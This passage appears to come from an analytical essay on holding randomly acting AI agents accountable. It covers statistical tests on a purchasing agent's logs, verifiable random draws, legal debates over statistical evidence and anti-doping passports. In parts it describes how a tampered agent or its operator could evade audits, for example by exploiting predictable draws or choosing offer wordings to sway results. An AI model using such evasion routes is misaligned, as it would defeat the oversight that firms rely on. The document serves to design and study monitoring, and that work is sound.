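An honest agent and the copy differ in 18% of tied rounds, so the witness would expose an honest agent within ten such rounds about 87% of the time. The replay would also be poor at detecting favouritism, because an agent that gives C 5% of its orders differs from the copy in 22% of rounds, only slightly more often than an honest one.

The technical report by Haeberlen and colleagues defines a log as valid if the software "could have produced" its outputs from its inputs. This definition is more lenient when applied to random choices. It protects the honest agent, but it also protects an agent that buys from C every time, because each of those purchases has a 1% chance under the claimed policy and the whole log is therefore possible.

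No other rule does better if accuracy is absolute, meaning that the rule never exposes an honest agent. Such a rule can't expose an agent for any log that an honest agent has some chance of producing. If every action of a deviating agent has a positive probability under the claimed policy, an honest agent could have produced any of its logs, so the rule never exposes it.

### Definitions that tolerate missed faults

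Several definitions of accountability already involve probabilities, but mostly to excuse missed faults.

PeerReview has an optional version of this sort. To guarantee completeness, every faulty node needs at least one correct witness. If up to 10% of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses, because a faulty node with 99 witnesses might have only faulty ones. With witnesses chosen at random, far fewer are enough. Let φ be the share of faulty nodes, N the number of nodes and ψ the number of witnesses per node. All of a node's witnesses are faulty with probability φ^ψ, so the chance that this happens to no node is about (1 − φ^ψ)^N. To keep the failure probability at or below P, the system needs

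ψ = ln[1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)] / ln φ

witnesses per node, rounded up. For P = 0.001, the numerator is −13.815 and the denominator is −2.303, which gives 5.9998, or six witnesses. Part of the message traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses, so going from 100 to six cuts that part by a factor of about 280.

Using fewer witnesses weakens only completeness. With too few, the system may miss some faults, but Haeberlen and colleagues point out that it still never exposes a correct node.

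Cryptographers have a more general definition, which Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) proposed in *Accountability*. Küsters and colleagues later applied it to electronic voting in *Formal Analysis of Chaumian Mix Nets with Randomized Partial Checking*. A judge examines the evidence and may blame particular participants. The protocol is λ-accountable for a stated goal if it meets two conditions:

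- Fairness: the probability that the judge blames an honest participant is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/ℓ as the security parameter ℓ, such as the length of the keys, grows.
- Completeness: the probability that the protocol misses its goal and the judge blames nobody is at most λ, apart from a negligible amount.

Fairness here is what PeerReview calls accuracy. That definition allows for the chance that somebody guesses a secret key, but not for the chance that an honest participant's random actions look like a deviation.

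A mix net shows how λ works. Voters encrypt their ballots in several layers, and a series of servers each remove some layers and shuffle the ballots, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes. To discourage this, each server shuffles twice and commits to both shuffles in advance. For each ballot between the two shuffles, the auditors toss a coin to decide whether the server must reveal where that ballot came from or where it went. The server never has to reveal both, so the votes stay secret.

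A server that swaps a ballot gets caught half the time. A server can also make two middle positions point back to the same ballot, which drops another ballot from the count. The auditors notice this only if both coin flips select the backward links, so the attack succeeds three times in four. Küsters and colleagues prove that no attack does better. The probability that more than k manipulated votes go undetected is at most (3/4)^(k+1), or 18% for more than five votes and 4% for more than ten. Lorek, Yung and Zagórski, in *Mirrored Commitment*, change what the servers commit to, so that the auditors can check each revealed link in both directions. This lowers the probability for k votes to (1/2)^k, which for six votes is 1.6% instead of 18%.

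An honest server can answer correctly however these coins land. The server also makes random choices when it shuffles, but the audit only checks that it used some valid shuffle, so a server that always used the same one would pass. A similar audit of the purchasing agent would check that every order went to an approved supplier, but would not check how often the agent chose each supplier.

Given a long enough log, a statistical test could reach a cryptographic level of certainty about the frequencies as well. A false-accusation rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ requires 88.7 nats of evidence. If C gets 5% of tied orders, gathering that evidence takes about 2,140 rounds on average, compared with 167 for a rate of 0.001. But the chance that an operator has misdescribed an honest agent is far higher than 2⁻¹²⁸, so stating a realistic error rate would be more useful.

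Newer definitions keep the strict rule on blame. In *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022), a verdict can be a logical formula, such as "A misbehaved, and so did B or C". This would suit a case in which either the operator or its model supplier must have changed something, but every verdict an honest judge reaches must still be true. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) analyses the public logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates, and likewise requires that the evidence never implicate an innocent party.

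Some looser definitions of accountability don't properly limit false blame. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) gives a working definition in which an entity is accountable if, whenever it violates a policy, there is a non-zero probability that it is or could be punished. The paper adds that bad luck shouldn't count as punishment, but it sets no maximum rate at which honest entities may be punished. *P-Accountability* (Xiao, Xiao and Wu, 2017) scores a system by how fully it identifies those responsible for each event, so naming one of three culprits earns a third of a point. Naming an innocent party and naming nobody both earn nothing, so a system that wrongly blames somebody for 10% of events can score as well as one that blames nobody for those events.

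### Putting a number on false accusations

Research on film piracy offers a definition that limits the risks of both accusing the innocent and missing the guilty. A distributor can hide a different string of bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy, so that a pirated copy can be traced to its source. But customers who compare their copies can find where they differ and mix the versions, and the result may resemble an innocent customer's codeword. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, call a scheme (ε, ε̂)-secure against groups of up to c pirates if the probability that it accuses one or more innocent customers is at most ε and the probability that it accuses none of the pirates is at most ε̂.

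They study a code that Gábor Tardos introduced in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*. For each position in the codeword, the distributor picks a probability p and gives each customer a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a pirated copy turns up, the distributor looks at the positions where it has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). Sharing a rare 1 therefore counts for more than sharing a common one. An innocent customer's expected score at each of these positions is

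p × √((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 0

The distributor accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold. Markov's inequality gives the limit on false accusations, as well as the guarantee for a single e-value.

For a million customers and ε = 0.001, each innocent customer's risk of being accused must be at most one in a billion. With groups of up to ten pirates, Tardos's original analysis then puts the chance of missing all the pirates below about 3 × 10⁻²³, a far stricter limit than the one on false accusations. Blayer and Tassa argue that the limit on false accusations should be the stricter one, because accusing an innocent customer is much worse than missing a pirate, who will probably strike again. Even if the scheme misses three quarters of the time, it catches somebody after four acts of piracy on average. They shortened the codewords by a factor of about four by setting the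 two limits separately and choosing better constants.

The distributor has an advantage over an AI agent's accuser because it chose the probabilities itself, so it knows exactly how an innocent customer's score varies. The accuser has to rely on what the operator claims.

Software that watches for crashed computers also accepts false alarms. Each computer regularly sends a short signal called a heartbeat, and a failure detector has to decide when a missing heartbeat means a crash. Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2004), in *On Accrual Failure Detectors*, proposed replacing the usual choice between trust and suspicion with a suspicion level on a continuous scale. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* calculates it as

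φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and F(t) is the estimated probability of a gap no longer than t. (This φ has nothing to do with the share of faulty nodes above.) At φ = 3, only one gap in 1,000 lasts that long. Hazelcast, which makes software for clusters of computers, warns its users that a low threshold can put the wrong computer under suspicion, while a high one detects real crashes more slowly.

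A graded scale lets a program take precautions at a low level of suspicion and save drastic action for a higher one, and a firm could use the running likelihood ratio in the same way. But φ would be a bad basis for accusations, because it is a p-value that resets with every heartbeat. With one heartbeat a second and a threshold of 3, a healthy computer would come under suspicion about 86 times a day. These false suspicions do little harm to a computer because the next heartbeat removes them.

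### A definition with two error rates

The definition below combines these ideas for agents that act at random, and does not come from any one of these works. Its four parameters are α and β for the two error rates, δ for the smallest deviation that the scheme must catch, and n for the number of actions it may use.

- Accuracy: if an agent's actual policy is within the accepted range around its claimed policy, the probability that the scheme ever exposes it is at most α.
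- Completeness: if an agent follows one of a stated set of deviating policies, and its KL divergence from every accepted policy is at least δ per action, the scheme exposes it within n actions with probability at least 1 − β.

The parameters constrain one another. If the operator's claim is exact and C actually gets 5% of tied orders, δ is 0.0414 nats. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, n must be about 340 rounds if the firm checks the test only once, and roughly 400 if it can check at any time.

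The definition must specify a set of deviations, because no test detects every deviation equally well. It must also average the divergence from the claimed policy over the situations that actually arise.

PeerReview ignores faults that no correct node can observe, which Haeberlen and colleagues justify by saying that such faults have little practical relevance. That justification doesn't work for deviations smaller than δ. An agent that gives C 1.1% of tied orders diverts real money, even though detecting it takes 141,000 rounds on average. If δ is published, the firm at least knows which losses the scheme may miss.

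### How the procedure changes

In PeerReview, the reference software defines in advance what counts as a fault for every witness. A statistical scheme must also fix the accepted policies, the suspected ones, the threshold and the starting point before the log begins. Otherwise two careful witnesses could reach opposite verdicts, and a dishonest one could search for a test that the agent happens to fail. If publishing the test would help agents evade it, the auditor can first publish a hash of the test's description and reveal the description later.

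Other people must be able to recompute the evidence, as they can in PeerReview, but they need more of the log. One mismatch in a replay proves a fault whatever the other entries contain. Five purchases from C prove very little if the accuser has left out 300 purchases from A, so the evidence has to cover every tied round since the agreed starting point. Deleting old entries is therefore riskier than in PeerReview, which lets nodes discard them after some months because its proofs don't depend on the rest of the log. A statistical scheme would need to save a running total signed by both the operator and the witnesses.

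When agents act at random, adding witnesses can raise the chance of exposing an honest one. PeerReview doesn't have this problem, because one correct witness with a proof is enough to convince everybody and witnesses never expose an honest node, however many there are. But if six witnesses test an honest random agent for six different deviations, each with α = 0.001, the chance that at least one of them exposes it could be as high as 0.6%. A Bonferroni correction brings that limit back to 0.1% by raising each threshold from 1,000 to 6,000, which adds about 43 rounds to the average detection time for the suspected favouritism. If the witnesses all run the same test on the same log, they get the same answer, so adding more doesn't increase the chance of error.

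Finally, findings have to be revocable. In PeerReview, an exposed node stays exposed forever, which is reasonable if the proof can't be wrong. A statistical finding can be wrong even when everyone has followed the rules. The operator should be able to reopen it with new evidence, such as a record of a shortage that the log omitted. A run of ordinary purchases after the accusation shouldn't be enough, because a deviating agent can easily start following its policy once it has been accused.

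### Making the draws checkable

An agent's operator could keep strict accuracy by recording the seed, the number from which the agent's random-number algorithm starts. The witness's copy then draws the same numbers as the agent. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest recording the seed for programs that use random numbers.

Suppose each of the purchasing agent's tied rounds gets a number between 0 and 1. The agent must buy from A if the number is below 0.90, from B if it is between 0.90 and 0.99, and from C otherwise. If the number is 0.43 and the agent buys from C, that one entry proves a deviation.

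But anyone who knows the seed can also predict future draws. If C learned that it would win the next tie, it could match the best offer instead of beating it. The operator could choose a new seed after each audit, but a dishonest operator would then pick seeds that favoured C.

Backes, Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, solve this with a calculation that is easy to check but hard to do without a secret. The operator multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, n. Anybody can cube a number and take the remainder after dividing by n. Going backwards, from the remainder to the number, is believed to be infeasible for anyone who doesn't know the primes. The scheme then works roughly as follows:

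1. The operator and the witnesses agree on a starting number. Each publishes the hash of a random number, and they then reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one participant is honest.
2. For each draw, the operator finds the number whose cube leaves the previous number as its remainder, and records it in the log.
3. The operator hashes this new number, together with its own name and the position of the draw, to get the random value that decides the action.
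4. A witness cubes the recorded number, checks that the remainder is the previous number, and repeats the hash.

With the tiny primes 5 and 11, n is 55. If the starting number is 8, the next is 2, because 2³ = 8. The one after that is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If n is suitable, each step has only one correct number, so the operator has no choice. The operator proves at the start that n is suitable, and the full design adds hashing that the security proof needs. Outsiders can see every past draw in the log, but this doesn't help them predict the next one.

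The scheme required little computation even on the hardware of the day. With a 1,024-bit n, which is too short by today's standards, generating a random value took 19 microseconds and checking one took 6.1. Backes and colleagues also tried the scheme on a simulated file server that charged its users by random sampling. The log grew by 0.3% and the traffic to auditors by 4.2%.

Detection also becomes much faster. To raise C's share from 1% to 5%, the agent has to disobey its draw in at least 4% of tied rounds, so a witness who checks every round catches it after 25 rounds on average. The table compares this with the likelihood-ratio test at α = 0.001.

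| C's actual share | Average rounds, likelihood-ratio test | Average rounds, checkable draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 167 | 25 |
| 3% | 524 | 50 |
| 2% | 1,763 | 100 |
| 1.1% | 141,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the bias now only doubles the detection time. C gains only one extra order before the witness has proof. An honest agent faces no risk from an unlucky run.

### What AI agents would need

The operator can still predict its own draws, a limitation that Backes and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who knows that the 57th tied round will go to C could save its largest order for that round. C might then receive much more than 1% of the money while getting only 1% of the orders.

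Mixing incoming messages into the hash makes prediction harder, but Backes and colleagues warn that colluding parties could choose their messages to influence the result. The operator could tell C which harmless rewording of its offer would make C win. If each rewording had a 1% chance of winning, they would find one after about 100 tries. Holding a fresh coin toss with the witnesses for every draw prevents this. It requires more communication, but a firm could probably handle that for a few tied orders a day.

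*CSAR* was designed for ordinary software, so readers have to infer what it would require for AI agents. It fits them best when a few lines of code make the random draw. The witness then needs only the code, the inputs and a reliable count of the tied rounds.

If a language model makes the choice itself, the witness needs the model, the exact prompt and every setting. The design gives auditors access to the program's internal state, which many companies would refuse. Backes and colleagues considered proofs that would keep the state secret, but found them far too inefficient for general use at the time.

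The witness's hardware may also give slightly different token probabilities from the agent's. If this changes one token in 10,000, an honest agent's 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of at least one mismatch. The witness could excuse mismatches where the random value falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, but strict accuracy then depends on knowing how large the numerical differences can get.

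Checking the draw also doesn't show whether the agent was right to make one. If the language model judges whether offers are tied and ordinary code picks the supplier, a dishonest operator can leave the code alone and have the model rate C's offer the best. An operator also has to adopt the scheme before the agent starts work, so for an existing log whose draws nobody can reproduce, the firm still has to choose an α.

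## Is statistical evidence enough to condemn an individual agent?

Suppose a firm runs 100 copies of the purchasing agent, and somebody has altered the settings of 99 of them to favour C. Nobody knows which copy is unaltered. The firm accuses copy 37 without opening its log, and the accusation has a 99% chance of being correct.

In another example, an agent comes from a group in which one in 1,000 deviates. Its log covers 200 tied rounds, in which it bought from A 170 times, from B 18 times and from C 12 times. The log is about 100,000 times as probable under the suspected policy as under the claimed one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of deviation is again about 99%.

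Many people would object to the first accusation but accept the second. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about pairs of cases like this, in which the probabilities are the same but the verdicts seem to differ.

### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

In February 1941, Betty Smith was driving in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She didn't get a clear look at the bus, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. In a civil case the claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, and the bus was probably Rapid Transit's. But the state's highest court ruled against her in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), saying that perhaps the "mathematical chances somewhat favour" her claim, but that this was not enough. The philosopher Martin Smith (2018),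 in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, calls the case a particularly clear counterexample to the more-likely-than-not standard.

It inspired several thought experiments, known as proof paradoxes:

- **Blue Bus:** A bus causes harm and nobody sees whose it is. The Blue Bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area.
- **Gatecrasher:** A thousand people attend an event, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there.
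- **Prisoners:** Ninety-nine of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. Nothing shows which one stayed out of it, and the prosecutor charges one of the 100.

Most people feel that the defendant should win in each case. Yet courts accept eyewitnesses whose reliability is no higher than these proportions. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* describes a 1992 experiment in which most participants, including most of the trial judges, would hold Blue Bus liable if an expert believed the bus was the company's, based on a tyre-matching method that is right 90% of the time. Most would not if the tracks simply matched nine of Blue Bus's ten buses and one of its rival's ten.

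Real courts are less consistent than the thought experiments suggest. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, say that courts often treat statistical evidence as inadmissible, but Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, finds no general ban on it. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, given that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith replies that a logo is more than a bare statistic. Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed definition of "purely statistical".

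### Did the deviation cause the evidence?

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that statistical evidence is not enough because it lacks a causal link to the disputed fact. Her main example is an accident caused by a taxi in a town where six cabs in ten are red. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain her testimony. If the red-cab company had just held a drunken party for its drivers, the party would explain the accident. The company's share of the town's cabs neither explains the accident nor is explained by the cab's being red.

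Thomson thought that a causal link provides a kind of guarantee, rather than making guilt more probable. Without that guarantee, she thought, a jury that reaches the right verdict is just lucky. She compares such a jury to Alfred, who knows that his friend Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he shouldn't tell Bert that he knows Bert will lose and that Bert may as well throw the tickets away.

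On this view, the 99-in-100 figure has no causal connection to anything that distinguishes copy 37 from the copy that escaped. But if the second agent favours C, its policy caused the purchases in its log. Thomson allows that numbers can be individualised evidence in this way, for example when a company's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

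But Gardiner points out in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* that the link exists only if the accusation is true. If the second agent is honest and had an unlucky run, no deviation caused its log, and the firm has no individualised evidence even though it is looking at the same entries. Thomson says a jury needs only to be sure enough that it has a guarantee, but the firm's confidence that it has one is still the 99% it started with.

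Gardiner also discusses Oppy, a man who sees a crowd sneaking into a venue as he walks past and joins it. The crowd's behaviour helped cause his, yet the proportion of gatecrashers still seems a poor reason to convict him. A neighbour's cheating, as in Vaid's experiments, is the same sort of causal evidence, but a firm that accused an agent on that evidence alone would not have looked at anything the agent did.

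### Would an honest agent have escaped?

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace causes with a counterfactual. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets. You can't know from the odds alone that it has lost, because you would believe the same thing if it had won. Reading the results in a newspaper can give you that knowledge, even if misprints make the chance of error just as high, because the paper would probably have printed your number if you had won.

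The firm would have accused copy 37 even if it had been the one that escaped. But the second agent would almost certainly have produced a different log if it had been honest, since only about one honest log in a million has 12 or more purchases from C in 200 tied rounds.

The tests in earlier sections already account for this difference. Membership of the batch has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the honest copy belongs to it as much as the altered ones do, so the whole 99% comes from the base rate. A rule of accusing every copy in the batch has a false-accusation rate of 100%. The second agent starts with a base rate of 0.1%, and the rest of the case against it comes from its own actions. A limit on the false-accusation rate is therefore a quantitative sensitivity requirement.

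Smith objects that sensitivity can't guide a court, because evidence is never sensitive to a false claim. A court would have to know whether the defendant was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was sensitive. A false-accusation rate largely avoids this problem, because the firm can calculate it without knowing whether the agent is honest, provided the claimed policy is accurate.

His other objection is harder to avoid. Looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop, and one customer carries out a television he has paid for. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home empty-handed and nobody would have arrested him. The evidence is then sensitive, but convicting him still seems wrong. Sensitivity depends on what Joe would have done instead of stealing, and the police don't know whether he would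 have gone home or paid.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a fetish. They distrust statistics for a practical reason. If a court will convict John because 98% of the crowd sneaked in, he gains nothing by buying a ticket.

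Gardiner replies that John could stay at home, and that most crimes don't have this structure. If a would-be thief doesn't steal, there is usually no theft to investigate. The incentive argument fits monitored agents better than it fits thieves, because a firm checks every agent whether or not anyone has misbehaved. If the firm condemns whole batches, an operator who finds a tampered copy has less reason to repair it.

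### Would a mistake need explaining?

Smith proposes that a verdict needs normic support. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says she saw a Blue Bus but the bus was another company's, there must be an explanation. Perhaps she lied, or the other company copied Blue Bus's livery. If the court relied on Blue Bus's 90% share of the buses and the bus was another company's, no such explanation is needed, because one bus in ten belongs to another company.

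This theory rejects the accusation against copy 37, which could just be the one that escaped. But it seems to reject the accusation based on the log too. An honest agent that buys from C 12 times in 200 rounds has been extraordinarily lucky, but that doesn't need a special explanation in Smith's sense, any more than a lottery win does. Smith says explicitly that normality is not a matter of frequency, so a longer log wouldn't justify the accusation either.

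A firm that accepted Smith's standard would need a different kind of record, one with checkable draws. An honest agent could not then buy from C by chance when the recorded number pointed to A. Either the software failed or somebody interfered. The standard would also let the firm use a log to choose which agents to investigate and then rely on what the investigation found, such as an altered configuration file.

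The firm's reason to accept the standard is less clear. Enoch and colleagues point out that a mistake does just as much harm whether or not it needs an explanation. Smith admits that he hasn't shown why the law should care about normic support. He also notes that a claim can have normic support and still have a low probability, for instance when a witness could have gone wrong in many different ways, so normic support would have to supplement a probability threshold rather than replace it.

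Gardiner has since defended another view, that proving guilt means ruling out the relevant alternatives to it, and that a higher standard of proof makes more remote alternatives relevant. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, connects this with knowledge, arguing that jurors don't know a defendant is guilty if they haven't ruled out the possibility that he is an exception to the statistics. The possibility that copy 37 is the exception is plainly relevant, since the firm knows that one copy is, and the figure of 99 in 100 doesn't rule it out.

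For the second agent, the firm has to consider innocent explanations, such as a shortage at A that the log omits or an accidental error in the claimed policy. Once it has excluded them, a one-in-a-million run of luck may be remote enough to ignore. A careful auditor would work this way, but the theory depends heavily on which alternatives count as "relevant". Without an independent way to decide that, it could merely relabel the doubts people already have.

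### The case for relying on statistics

Legal probabilists, who use probability theory to analyse evidence and verdicts, can treat the two accusations alike. Theirs is a minority view among legal scholars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a simple argument supports it. The firm makes one mistake if it suspends all 100 copies and 99 if it suspends none. David Papineau has argued similarly that courts should care whether their verdicts are true, and that insisting on knowledge hinders this aim.

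Ross argues that bare statistics are sometimes enough. An individual who sees strong statistics can hedge by believing only that John probably sneaked in, but a court can't hedge, because it has to find for one side. Rules about what individuals may believe therefore don't settle what courts may do. Ross also argues against particular uses of statistics. Prosecuting all 100 prisoners would mean knowingly convicting an innocent man. Even if women committed 99.9% of thefts of games consoles, a court shouldn't convict a woman on that basis, because repeated use of such figures would oppress a whole group.

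A firm is in a better position than a court because it can hedge. It can pause copy 37, send its orders elsewhere and open the log. If the log showed 91 purchases from A, nine from B and none from C, the probability of deviation would fall from 99% to about 61%. After 1,000 tied rounds, an honest copy's log would almost certainly clear it. The first accusation may seem wrong largely because the firm hadn't checked the log. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same puzzle arises if somebody has deleted the log.

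*Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that someone who cared only about accuracy would treat both kinds of evidence alike. In its example, a defendant is guilty with probability n/10 when a magic ten-sided die shows the number n. A court that convicts only above 80% will convict on a 9 or a 10, so 95% of its convictions will be correct. The accuracy of a court's convictions therefore depends on how far above the threshold the evidence usually falls. Every copy in the altered batch has exactly a 99% probability of guilt, whereas some logs that pass a 99% threshold will be far above it. If the firm has time to pursue only a few agents, it will make fewer mistakes by starting with those that have the strongest logs against them.

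### Matches found by searching a database

DNA evidence is the main real-world test of these theories. When police have a sample from a crime scene but no suspect, they sometimes compare it with a database of genetic profiles. A match is called a cold hit. Smith cites cases from Tennessee, Ohio and California in which courts convicted on little more than a cold hit, though other such prosecutions ended in acquittals or reversals on appeal.

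How much a cold hit proves depends on how rare the profile is and how many people could have left the sample. Suppose five million people could have left it, and one person in 10 million shares the profile by chance. If each of the five million was equally likely to be the source before the search, the matching person has about a 67% chance of being the source (ignoring the people whom the search rules out). If the profile occurs in one person in a billion, the chance rises to 99.5%. Even then, the source may have left the sample innocently.

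The theories also disagree about DNA cold hits. Under Smith's standard, a court cannot convict on a cold hit alone, because two people can share a profile by chance. He treats this as a possible reason to doubt either such convictions or his theory. Enoch and colleagues consider DNA evidence sensitive, because if the culprit had stayed at home, he would have left no sample. Ross considers it purely statistical and thinks courts may reasonably convict on it in some cases.

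An agent flagged when a firm screens 10,000 logs resembles a cold hit from a DNA database. Even if all 10,000 agents are honest, the chance that at least one reaches a likelihood ratio of 100,000 could be as high as 10%. Unlike DNA evidence, which is used to identify who left a trace, an authentic log is agreed to come from the accused agent, and the dispute is about which policy the agent was following at the time.

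### A charge about a pattern

Di Bello, in *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, thinks the problem is a mismatch between evidence and accusation. In a variant of Prisoners with factory workers, the figure of 99 in 100 doesn't show whether the accused man held the guard, punched him or stood aside. A murder charge should specify what the defendant did. But some charges concern a pattern of behaviour. If far more patients die on one nurse's shifts, and random allocation rules out other explanations, Di Bello thinks the figures could support a charge of exposing patients to a higher risk of death, even though they don't show that the nurse killed any particular patient.

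Deviation from a claimed policy is a charge of this second type. A long log is specific evidence about that charge, but the figure for the batch is not specific to copy 37.

The log is much weaker evidence if the firm instead wants its money back for one particular order from C. Suppose the agent makes an honest draw for each order and then diverts some of A's orders to C. At the suspected rates, four in five of its purchases from C are diverted and the rest are honest draws. The claim that this order was diverted is therefore 80% likely to be right, but it has the same weakness as the claim against John. The firm would do better to claim for the estimated total loss.

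### Is a copy an individual?

All these theories assume that the accused is separate from the rest of the group. John either bought a ticket or didn't, whatever the others did. Copies of an agent may not be separate in this way.

Suppose ten copies of an agent run from one shared configuration, which nobody can change for one copy alone. Each copy has played 20 tied rounds, and together they produced the 200-round log with 12 purchases from C. If their draws are independent, the likelihood ratio of 100,000 applies to the configuration, and so to every copy, including one that has never bought from C. One copy's purchases are evidence about the others because all the copies have the same policy and their purchases are draws from it. In Thomson's terms, the shared configuration is a common cause of what every copy does.

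In the batch of 100, somebody altered the copies one at a time, so copy 37 has its own policy, which the firm can't infer from other copies' logs. For these theories, then, the individual is whatever can deviate separately. This may be a model, a configuration or a single running copy, and the firm has to find out which before it combines logs.

Some objections to statistical evidence are about respect for people. *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* attributes to David Wasserman the objection that a court fails to respect a defendant's autonomy if it infers what he did from what others like him do. Smith thinks we wrong Joe even by privately believing, on the basis of the 99 stolen televisions, that he is a thief. It is hard to see how copy 37 could be wronged in this way unless it can make choices of its own in a morally important sense, or has interests that a false belief could harm. If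 neither is true, switching it off because of the 99% figure is more like recalling a batch of 100 brakes, which a manufacturer can do without claiming that any particular one is defective.

Accusing the operator is different from accusing the copy. If 100 operators each control one copy, and 99 of them took money from C, then accusing copy 37's operator attributes a dishonest choice to one person because other people made it. The operator could lose contracts and reputation, and can complain just as John can. If an outsider altered the copies, the operator may have done nothing wrong even if copy 37 is one of the 99 that were altered. Either way, the firm can stop using copy 37 today, but it should read the log and hear from the operator before calling anybody dishonest.

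## How does anti-doping set a threshold for each athlete?

Anti-doping authorities use the athlete biological passport to track an athlete's blood and urine values over several years and look for changes that doping would explain. An athlete can therefore be banned on the statistics of their own record, even if no drug is found. The Associated Press' *Italian rider De Bonis loses doping ban appeal* reports that the cyclist Francesco De Bonis never tested positive but lost an appeal in 2011 against a two-year ban over his blood values.

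ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026), a guide from the International Testing Agency, lists separate modules for blood manipulation, steroids and growth hormone. The blood module follows haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the percentage of red blood cells that are newly made, called reticulocytes. An athlete can raise haemoglobin with a transfusion or with injections of the hormone erythropoietin (EPO). When the injections stop, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. High haemoglobin with few reticulocytes is therefore suspicious, and *Altitude and Erythropoietin* gives the formula that combines the two:

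OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

### From population limits to personal ones

Some sports federations used to bar athletes from starting if their blood values exceeded a limit that was the same for everyone. *A third generation approach to detect erythropoietin abuse in athletes*, a proposal from 2006, explains that such limits had to be high because blood values differ so much among healthy people. An athlete with naturally low haemoglobin could therefore dope heavily and stay below the limit.

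The passport uses a statistical model by Pierre-Edouard Sottas and colleagues, called the adaptive model, which starts with limits for the whole population and moves towards the athlete's own range as samples accumulate. A simplified version for haemoglobin needs three numbers, chosen here for illustration. Suppose healthy male athletes have personal averages that centre on μ = 15.0 grams per decilitre (g/dL), with a standard deviation of τ = 0.8. Each athlete's samples then vary around his own average with a standard deviation of σ = 0.55, which includes measurement error. After n samples with mean x̄, the best estimate of his personal average is

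m = (μ/τ² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

and 99% of his next values should fall within

m ± 2.576 × √[σ² + 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²)]

Before an athlete gives any samples, his limits are 12.5 and 17.5. If his first value is 15.4, the estimate of his average becomes 15.3 and the limits narrow to 13.4 and 17.1.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *International Biathlon Union v. Evgeny Ustyugov* (2025) contains a series of 19 samples from a Russian biathlete, two of them invalid. The table shows some of the valid values, each with the limits that the simplified model gives before that value is included.

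| Sample | Date | Haemoglobin (g/dL) | Limits before the sample | Outside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 January 2010 | 15.4 | 12.5–17.5 | No |
| 2 | 28 January 2010 | 17.6 | 13.4–17.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 26 October 2010 | 17.0 | 14.5–17.9 | No |
| 9 | 22 January 2013 | 17.8 | 15.2–18.2 | No |
| 10 | 30 January 2013 | 18.5 | 15.3–18.3 | Yes |
| 14 | 26 July 2013 | 18.6 | 15.5–18.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 27 January 2014 | 17.0 | 15.6–18.5 | No |
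| 19 | 14 February 2014 | 19.0 | 15.6–18.5 | Yes |

Over the whole series, the simplified model flags the same four haemoglobin values as the official software did, though the official limits may have differed. The official model also adjusts for sex, age, ethnic background, type of sport and altitude, according to *Athlete biological passport* (2024), a review.

The range narrowed from 5.0 to 2.9 g/dL but also moved upwards. Sample 2 was abnormal, yet it stayed in the record and raised the upper limit from 17.1 to 17.9. By sample 9, a value of 17.8 counted as normal for this athlete, although it would have exceeded the upper limit for a first sample.

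Personal limits make doping easier to detect. In the simplified model, if an athlete raises his haemoglobin by 1 g/dL from a personal average of 15.0, a given sample falls outside the population limits only about 0.3% of the time. After ten clean samples, it falls outside his personal limits 20% of the time.

### What counts as abnormal

The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)* sets the range at 99%, so half a percent of normal values should fall above it and half a percent below. A value outside the range for a primary marker, such as haemoglobin or the OFF-score, is an "atypical passport finding". Under the 2023 rules, the software also automatically flagged abnormal sequences of up to five values, at a stricter level of 99.9%. The 2027 rules drop this automatic flag, and the unit that manages the passport decides whether an expert should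 look at the sequence.

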